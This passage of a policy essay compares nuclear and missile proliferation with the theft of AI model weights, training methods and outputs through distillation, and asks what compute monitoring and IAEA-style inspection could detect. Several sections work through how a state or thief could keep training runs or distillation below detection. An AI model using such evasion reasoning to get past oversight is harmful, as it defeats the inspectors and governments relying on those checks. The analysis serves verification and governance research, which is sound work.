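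The reply is more persuasive about a state that races openly. Such a state would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions. A thief with a small fleet can avoid both problems, because it has little to fortify and can negotiate while appearing to be behind.

### Resilience as an alternative

Recent proposals from RAND rely less on catching a rival in time. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when a state gains complete control. Under his proposed "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each kept up in AI and prepared its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,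 also want to discourage conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

Resilience is less vulnerable to theft because it does not depend on knowing who has which model. A well-protected power grid is as hard to attack with a stolen model as with one the attacker developed. Mazarr also wants each side to keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to escape punishment, which would deter someone who had secretly stolen a model as much as any other attacker.

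But resilience does not stop a thief from starting a recursion and losing control of the result. Mazarr also proposes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which is nearly the opposite of what the MAIM paper recommends. Hiding and dispersal would protect the infrastructure from attack but make it harder for rivals to judge what was going on inside. Each additional site that held the weights would also need guarding against theft.

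Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, though they think it might if an intelligence explosion were evidently under way. They put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which they think could succeed even if other agreements fail. Such research would also somewhat reduce the danger from stolen weights. A thief gets the weights without the people who know how to keep the model under control, and would be more likely to control it if the methods had already been shared.

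## Nuclear and missile transfers that production monitoring missed

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because a state can buy or steal much of a weapons programme instead of producing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects civilian nuclear sites under agreements called safeguards. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it goes into a weapon.

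The main method is bookkeeping. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how each site submits an itemised list of its material, giving the type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors compare the list with earlier records and their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, adds 100 and ships out 80. It should have 520. If inspectors find only 510, the missing 10 kilograms are more than the 8 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

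This method can expose a diversion from known production, but not a plant that a state never declared or the sale of designs and equipment that contain no nuclear material. It also doesn't cover missiles.

### Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Gas centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Each centrifuge contributes only a little enrichment, so a weapons programme needs thousands of them.

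In May 1972, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan joined a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Urenco's Dutch partner asked him in late 1974 to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and nobody supervised him for the 16 days he had them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

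Accounts differ on when the Dutch became suspicious. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he was hired, but *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file, dates the first concerns to 1975. His employer moved him off centrifuge work that year, but he could still visit the Netherlands afterwards because the seriousness of his actions did not become known until 1979. In Hansard (1979), a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had kept their partners in the dark "for four long years".

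Pakistan still had to build the machines and a plant to house them. It bought electrical equipment and 6,200 steel tubes in Europe, first enriched uranium in April 1978, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. The IAEA had no right to inspect the plant because Pakistan had not joined the NPT. But American intelligence found out about it, and the United States cut off aid in April 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help and imposed no serious sanctions. Outsiders could therefore see the programme for several years but did not stop it.

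### Khan's sales to Libya

Khan later sold what he had learned to Libya. Unlike Pakistan, Libya was an NPT member, and its safeguards agreement had been in force since 1980. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs what Libya bought.

Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a Libyan official decided the country lacked the people and industry to use it. In 1991, Libya paid for drawings and some parts, but thought them poor value. In 1997, it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Its engineers did not successfully test a single centrifuge until October 2000. Libya then ordered 10,000 of a better model, and large numbers of parts began arriving in December 2002, but without the rotating components. Around the start of 2002, Khan's network also supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.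 The IAEA concluded that Libya could not make the components.

Intelligence and an intercepted shipment exposed the transfers to Libya. In October 2003, authorities diverted a German ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and found parts for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later, nearly 20 years after Khan's first offer and six years after the first complete machines arrived.

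Between 1984 and 1990, while the IAEA was inspecting Libya's declared research reactor, Libya irradiated several dozen small uranium samples there and separated a little plutonium without reporting it. Even so, the 2008 report's finding that none of Libya's declared material had gone missing was correct.

### Syria's reactor

North Korea helped Syria build a reactor near Deir ez-Zor. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, American intelligence officials believed the two countries' nuclear cooperation had begun "probably as early as 1997". They started collecting evidence of the cooperation in 2001 but did not realise the building was a reactor until the spring of 2007. Israel bombed it that September. The IAEA did not receive the evidence until April 2008, as its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008)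 records.

Syria denied everything, obstructed the investigation and cleared the site. The case remained open until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors in. In July 2026, it told the IAEA about a site the old government had never declared. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in Syria, mostly as fuel rods, and that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself.

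When Israel bombed the reactor, Syria still had to finish building it, load the fuel, run it long enough to produce plutonium and separate the plutonium in another plant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the IAEA linked one site to "planned reprocessing activities", meaning plutonium separation. The remaining steps gave Israel time to act, but the fuel, a physical stock of the kind that safeguards are meant to count, stayed hidden for almost 19 years after the attack. Uranium is so dense that 73 tonnes of it takes up less than four cubic metres.

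### Complete missiles for Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia bought finished DF-3 missiles, which have a range of nearly 2,000 miles, from China. China had designed them for nuclear warheads but supplied a version with conventional ones. The Saudi ambassador to Washington visited Beijing in July 1985, shortly after Congress had refused to sell the kingdom aircraft and short-range missiles, and Saudi Arabia and China settled the details in 1986. NTI's *Saudi Rattles Its Saber* dates the first delivery to 1987, hidden in a shipment of Chinese weapons that Saudi Arabia had bought for Iraq.

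Saudi Arabia needed bases, launch pads and trained crews for its Chinese missiles, but it did not have to develop or manufacture anything. The construction work exposed the deal nearly two years after it was made. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Threat to Mideast Military Balance*, an American official who tracked the world's airstrips noticed in early March 1988 that a new one in the Saudi desert looked like a Chinese missile site, and other specialists agreed within 48 hours. Analysts had already seen signs of Chinese arms reaching Saudi Arabia, but they assumed the arms were on their way to another country, and they were paying more attention to Iran and the Gulf.

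Even then, American officials underestimated the purchase, believing that Saudi Arabia had bought 20 to 24 missiles. *Saudi Arabia*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, gives a later figure of 50 missiles and nine launchers. An American official said that the missiles were still not operational in late 1989, and the first report that they were operational came in June 1990. The United States therefore had more than a year's warning before anyone could use them, although it had missed the sale and the delivery.

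### How governments tried to close the gaps

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also declare activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and report exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places at short notice.

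Inspectors can also swab walls and equipment, since handling uranium leaves microscopic particles behind. In Libya, they found particles of enriched uranium, which Libya said had come in on foreign equipment. Inspectors then tested centrifuge parts from Pakistan, and the results supported Libya's explanation. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples taken in Syria in 2024, 17 years after the bombing of the reactor, contained processed natural uranium. The samples came from a place connected with the reactor.

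The Protocol has helped to uncover smaller violations, such as the secret enrichment experiments that South Korea disclosed in 2004 while preparing its first declarations. It may also have discouraged others, though that is hard to measure. But it did not expose any of the transfers above. Libya accepted it only after giving up its programme. Syria has still not brought it into force, as Britain's representative pointed out this September (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*), and the breakthrough there came from a change of government.

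Intelligence agencies detected these transfers better than production monitoring did, but governments often kept the findings to themselves. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that they could keep watching him. The IAEA received the evidence of Syria's reactor only after the reactor had been destroyed. An intelligence service that detects a theft of model weights would face the same choice between protecting its source and telling inspectors.

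Suppliers have also tightened their export rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on controls for nuclear exports, covers many goods with both civilian and military uses. Khan's network evaded national controls by spreading its orders across 13 countries. A Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, restricts sales only by its members, and neither China nor Saudi Arabia belongs to it, according to NTI's *Saudi Arabia Missile Overview*. China reportedly sold the kingdom more accurate DF-21 missiles in 2007. That time, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Reported Ballistic Missile Sale to Saudi Arabia*, the United States reportedly went along with the sale after CIA experts confirmed that the missiles were not designed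 to carry nuclear warheads.

Stopping shipments in transit produced the clearest success. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the BBC China seizure led to a raid in Johannesburg, where police found equipment for running 1,000 centrifuges. But the searchers missed a container on the ship. It reached Libya in March 2004 with more centrifuge parts, and the Libyans reported it.

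### Designs, material or finished weapons?

Khan's blueprints, Syria's fuel and the Saudi missiles each resemble stolen weights in some respects. The table's times for the historical cases come from the dates above. The time for weights is a guess that assumes the thief already has suitable chips and competent engineers.

| Transfer | Does the original owner have less afterwards? | What the recipient still needs | Time until use |
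|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge designs, to Pakistan | No | A plant, thousands of machines, uranium | Over two years to enrich any uranium, about ten to have enough for a bomb |
| Help with a reactor, to Syria | No | A finished reactor, fuel, a plant to separate plutonium | Never reached |
| Complete missiles, to Saudi Arabia | Yes | Bases, launch pads, crews | About three years |
| Model weights, to a thief | No | Chips, serving software, staff | Days or weeks |

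Model weights can be copied, like a blueprint, and are ready to use, like a finished missile. Plutonium accounting relies on material being in only one place at a time. A developer whose weights are copied still has the original file, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Counting Urenco's drawings after Khan left would have failed to reveal his copying for the same reason.

Most of what slowed Pakistan and Libya would not slow a thief with weights. Libya shows that blueprints can be of little use to a country without the industry to build from them. In the 1980s, it also acquired microfiches of detailed plans for four nuclear facilities, including one that could have recovered about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. The plans lacked the most sensitive parts, and the IAEA found no sign that Libya had built any of the four. Weights already contain the results of training, so a thief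 can skip the equivalent of building and running the plant. Once the model is working, it can also help write software to run it faster.

The Saudi missile purchase is a closer comparison, but a stolen model would be harder to detect. Analysts spotted the missiles because Saudi Arabia had to build new bases in an empty desert, whereas a state with large data centres could run a stolen model in them. Saudi Arabia also had only as many missiles as China sold it, while a thief could run as many copies of a model as its chips allowed.

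Chips are the part of a stolen-weights operation that most resembles nuclear hardware. They are physical, factory-made goods, so treaty inspectors could count them much as the IAEA counts centrifuges. But centrifuges designed to enrich uranium have few other uses, so a secret hall full of them is strong evidence of a violation, whereas two thousand AI chips could belong to an ordinary business such as a bank. Enrichment also leaves uranium particles that inspectors can detect, and AI chips leave no such trace. The nearest equivalent is a watermark hidden in the weights, which investigators can read only if they obtain the file.

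Nuclear inspectors had begun to worry about digital copying before there were model weights worth stealing. According to the IAEA report on Libya, much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, "existed in electronic form", which made it easier to use and spread. Inspectors sealed the documents that Libya handed over, but people in the network had similar material on their computers. Anyone who copied those files would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb, whereas a thief with copied weights needs only chips, which can be bought.

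### Borrowing the IAEA's tools for AI

Several researchers have asked whether an "IAEA for AI" could work. Krawec instead examines 24 of the agency's tools one by one, judging whether each has a counterpart for model development or for compute. The study rates how technically difficult each would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start, and it discusses three in detail.

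Krawec thinks the most feasible is a public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The IAEA's system searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media for relevant items, adds new ones twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then check the labels. Researchers could build something similar for AI without government permission. It might help them notice a laboratory whose results seem too good for its known staff and chips, but if a thief published nothing, the database would have little to collect.

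Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States already send the IAEA extra trade data, and AI developers could also publish more about audits, misuse and compute. A developer might report the theft of its weights, but only if it knew about it, and the thief would have no reason to disclose anything.

The third tool is an itemised inventory, in which data centre operators would submit confidential lists of their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment to a central authority. Krawec considers this sound in concept but unlikely to be adopted soon, since no such authority exists. Like the chip counts in a training treaty, an inventory would limit the hardware available to a thief but would not show which models that hardware was running.

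These ratings concern how easily someone could introduce a tool, and Krawec does not estimate how often any of them would catch a cheat. The nuclear record is not much help here, because the IAEA's methods work best on material that inspectors can weigh, and the agency has had decades to develop them under a treaty with almost universal membership. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about verifying computation, because cryptography can prove facts about digital work that have no nuclear equivalent. But they accept that one state cannot reliably learn what another is computing from satellites and spies, so their stronger methods need the inspected state's cooperation.

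Krawec's most useful recommendation for detecting theft is to copy the IAEA's practice of checking a state's declarations against inspectors' findings and outsiders' reports. In 2007, members of Khan's network told the IAEA about pre-1995 dealings that Libya had left out of its account, even though it had promised full openness. Libya then supplied the details. AI inspectors could similarly compare a state's declared models with its training records, its engineers' accounts and intelligence from other governments. A thief could keep its story consistent more easily than Libya could, because it would not need a foreign supply network whose members might talk.

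## Stolen methods and harvested outputs

A company or state that steals a rival's training methods knows how to build a better model but still has to train one, much as Pakistan still had to build centrifuges after A. Q. Khan stole the blueprints. Distillation also requires some training, because the developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. Both therefore leave inspectors some training to find, though less than if the developer had worked alone.

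### How a better method shrinks a training run

An algorithmic insight is a method that gives the same capability for less training compute. It might be a better network design or a better way of choosing data. If a capability used to need C FLOP and the method cuts that by a factor k, then:

new training compute = C / k

At k = 10, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train takes 10^25. The smaller run is well below the thresholds in California and New York, and only just reaches the EU's. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would need 3,250 H100s and less than 5 megawatts, instead of 32,500 H100s and 46 megawatts. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, satellites would probably find the larger site but miss the smaller one.

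A thief with plenty of chips might prefer to keep the run at 10^26 FLOP and get a model that would otherwise have taken 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors would detect that run as easily as before, but they would underestimate the model's capabilities if they judged it by its training compute.

Methods also improve without theft. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes 27 months, with a range of 17 months to nearly four years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the improvement was about fourfold a year, which would make it tenfold in 20 months. So a thief who steals a tenfold improvement that nobody else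 has gains roughly two years on the rest of the field.

These estimates assume k is the same for large and small runs, which Gundlach and colleagues (2025) dispute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In experiments on small models, Gundlach and colleagues could trace less than a tenfold gain to the innovations they tested, and they estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Including that effect, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain at the frontier.

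If they are right, small runs improved by less than a hundredfold in eleven years, or less than tenfold in five and a half. A thief's gain from a stolen method would then depend on how many chips it had. Suppose a method gives k = 2 for runs of 10^22 FLOP and k = 10 for runs of 10^26, rising by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, k would be about 4.5. A thief that stayed under the cap would get less than half the benefit available at 10^26 FLOP, and to get the rest it would need a cluster large enough to be noticed.

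That would be good news for compute monitoring, but it rests mainly on one design change, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found that many other innovations helped small and large training runs about equally. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether their current secrets mainly help large runs or help runs of all sizes.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

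The best-documented theft of AI know-how is the Google insider case that Thiergart describes. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds around other companies' chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The indictment does not mention model weights.

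Know-how of this kind mostly reduces the chip-days a training run needs, not the FLOP. If stolen software raised a cluster's utilisation from 20% to 40%, a run would take the same number of operations but half the chip-days. A FLOP threshold would still cover the run, but inspectors would have to detect a cluster half the size or a run half as long.

Google took 19 months to discover the copying. Its security staff noticed a separate, smaller upload in early December 2023, The Wire China reports from the trial. An investigator questioned Ding, had him sign a statement that he had deleted the files, and closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads. Later that month, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Google only then searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January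 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google's logs had recorded the uploads, but its software tracks about six million uploads and downloads a day, and nobody had noticed these. Google found them because Ding advertised his experience in public, which an intelligence service would not do. A more careful theft could therefore stay hidden for longer than nineteen months. Court cases generally understate how long thefts stay hidden, because they include only the thefts that someone discovered.

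In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

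The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The United States has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

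China probably gained little from the files. Ding's start-up promised investors that it would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, but prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild the system from the files. A recipient would have needed skilled people to use them, as Libya did with its centrifuge drawings.

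Skilled people can also take methods with them without copying anything. When a Chinese business partner asked about Google's internal library, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once someone had left the job. Trade-secret law is stricter than that, but engineers often move between AI companies, and logs can't record what they remember.

### Training on a rival's answers

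In distillation, the copier sends a rival's model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This does not require access to the rival's offices or internal network. If the answers include worked reasoning, the copier's model can learn to reason in much the same way. The copier needs a capable model to start from, because the answers cover only a small part of what a model learns in its main training run.

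The extra training is small. In the largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, the copiers collected about 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, that makes 28.8 billion tokens. Training the worked example's model on them would take:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.88 × 10^10) ≈ 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1/700 of the compute used in the model's original run. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would finish it in 12 hours, or in five days if the answers were ten times as long. Inspectors would probably not notice it among a data centre's other jobs, but they could still see the run that produced the copier's starting model.

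The larger saving comes from compute that someone else has already used. Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, a developer's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Even if that includes answers from a rival's model, generating 28.8 billion tokens with a model of the same size would add only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute used to train the rival's model would still count only towards the rival's total.

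### The 2026 campaigns

American companies made their most detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune (2026)).

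Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, of extraction on a larger scale. Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter in which Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company and warned that distillation could help China match the capabilities of Anthropic's advanced Mythos Preview model sooner.

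On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They write that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

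The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is weak evidence for this, because billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions in a frontier model's training data. However, a model learns far more from a good answer than from an average web page of the same length. The list of models that Moonshot AI copied includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

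Developers are more likely to notice distillation than weight theft, because every prompt passes through their own servers. Reuters had seen Anthropic's letter within three weeks of the end of the Alibaba campaign. But Anthropic can count only the exchanges it has identified, and the agencies issued their warning nearly two years after they believe the campaigns began.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The foreign ministry called the accusations smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation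 advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

The companies have mostly been quieter. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

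The ministry is right that distillation is normal. Developers often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and the American agencies also call it legitimate and useful. But this does not answer Anthropic's complaint that the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms of service. American companies can distil an openly published Chinese model without doing either, provided they keep to its licence.

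### DeepSeek's cheap training run

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the most disputed example of a strong model trained with little compute. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which by the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and V3 beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Taken at face value, these figures imply a k of about 12 for DeepSeek's methods.

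DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. It acknowledged in its report that this left out earlier research and experiments. Amodei argued that V3 roughly fit the usual trend in costs, since it came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

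The FLOP figure depends only on the model's size and the number of training tokens, so none of these objections changes it. Outsiders can check the size because DeepSeek published the weights, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own count of the tokens. The agencies' objection matters more for explaining the saving, because if V3 learned much from American models, part of that k came from other companies' training runs and not from better methods.

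The advisory's evidence on this is muddled. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and its reasoning model, R1. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later. As written, the list cannot explain why the original models were cheap.

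Earlier claims about DeepSeek fit the dates better. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. When R1 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web data used to train V3 would have contained some AI-generated text. Some distillation seems plausible, but nobody has shown publicly how much of the saving it explains.

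### How much capability did the copying add?

American officials describe the gains from distillation only in general terms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The September advisory refers to "significantly shorter" development timelines. There seems to be no public measurement of how much any of the six companies gained.

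Published experiments suggest that the gain from training on a stronger model's harvested answers could be large or small, depending on what the answers contain. Gudibande and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters at first found the results competitive with ChatGPT. More careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the answers did not cover, because the models had learned ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge.

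DeepSeek's R1 paper reports more success with training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's open models, with 32 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's full reasoning. The trained model solved 73% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

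The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba gathered 36 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek used, but those exchanges were not necessarily more useful. DeepSeek could select from R1's complete reasoning, while American companies usually hide their models' reasoning or show customers only a summary. Measuring the gain from the harvested answers would require training the same starting model with and without them, and only the accused companies have what is needed to do that.

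### What training remains to be seen

| What the thief takes | What it gains | Training still needed | What others might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A complete model, but not the method for building the next one | None | The chips running the model |
| Algorithmic insight | A cheaper way to build this model and later ones | A full run, k times smaller | The smaller run |
| Cluster software | More work from each chip | A full run with the same FLOP | The run, on fewer chips or for less time |
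| Outputs | Some of the model's abilities, mainly on the topics covered | A starting model and a short extra run | The starting model's run, and the prompts arriving at the developer |

Weight theft gives the thief the most complete result and leaves the least training for monitors to detect. Stolen methods may be worth more in the long run because the thief can reuse them for its next model.

Stolen weights also make distillation easier to hide. A thief running the model on its own chips doesn't need an account, and the developer never sees the prompts. The fleet in the worked example could produce 28.8 billion tokens in 16 hours. The thief could also record the probability the model gives each possible next token, and another model can learn more from these probabilities than from the chosen tokens alone. The thief could then train a model of its own design, whose weights would not match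 the stolen file.

### Would lower thresholds or research limits help?

To keep covering the same level of capability, lawmakers have to divide their training-compute threshold by k. If methods improve threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A law could schedule these reductions using published estimates of progress. But if a method is secret, only its developer and the thief know its k, so the schedule would lag behind both of them. Each reduction would also bring more honest developers under the law. A power to designate individual models on the basis of tests, like the European Commission's, suits this problem better because it doesn't require knowing k, though it works only for models that officials can test.

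A lower compute threshold would do little about distillation. A threshold low enough to cover the extra run calculated above, below 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would also cover a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning. Lawmakers could instead base rules on where a model's training data came from, as New York's original provision on distilled models partly did. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra run would cost about $50,000, so it would have met that provision's $5 million minimum only if the cost of its starting model also counted.

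American export controls do not currently cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026). The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers could make distillation less worthwhile without revealing that the company had noticed, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers and not know why.

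Limits on AI research, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty, slow the discovery of new methods but do not remove knowledge of existing ones. If a member had secretly stolen a method before the treaty that made training ten times as efficient, it could use a legal run of 10^24 FLOP to get results that used to take 10^25. The draft's review of training code would help more than its limits on research, because inspectors could spot a method that was not on the approved list.

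The same review would cover the distillation run above if the treaty's officials asked where the data came from. It would miss distillation into smaller models. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same 28.8 billion tokens takes about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to require approval under the draft.

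## How long a stolen model stays useful

A stolen model stays as it was when it was stolen, while its developer keeps training better ones. This is the best reply to the argument that theft bypasses compute monitoring. If frontier models go out of date quickly, a thief who wants to keep up must soon steal again or train its own model, and inspectors could detect the training run.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons, which are roughly the lengths of task they can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. After t months, the frontier is therefore ahead of a stolen model by a factor of:

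2^(t / 3.6)

That is 3.2 after six months and 10 after a year.

Catching up by training a new model would take far more chips than running the stolen one. A training run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP would occupy the whole Omaha site for 90 days. The 10,000 chips in the worked example's research programme would need about five years for the same run. Training a successor within months would therefore require a site large enough for satellites to find.

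### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task that takes people about an hour might be writing a script to convert data from one format to another. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks with checkable answers.

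A time horizon ten times as long does not make a model ten times as powerful or useful. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results, which has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^b)

Here b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Models' measured 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which implies that b is about 0.86. If that ratio still holds, a model whose horizon is a tenth of the newest model's would succeed 12% of the time on tasks that the newest model completes half the time, and 55% of the time on tasks that the newest model completes 90% of the time.

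A year-old stolen model would therefore fail more often, but it could still do a lot of the same work. Where software can check the answers, the thief can also let the model try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of success, would give a 47% chance of at least one success. In practice, retrying helps less than this because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

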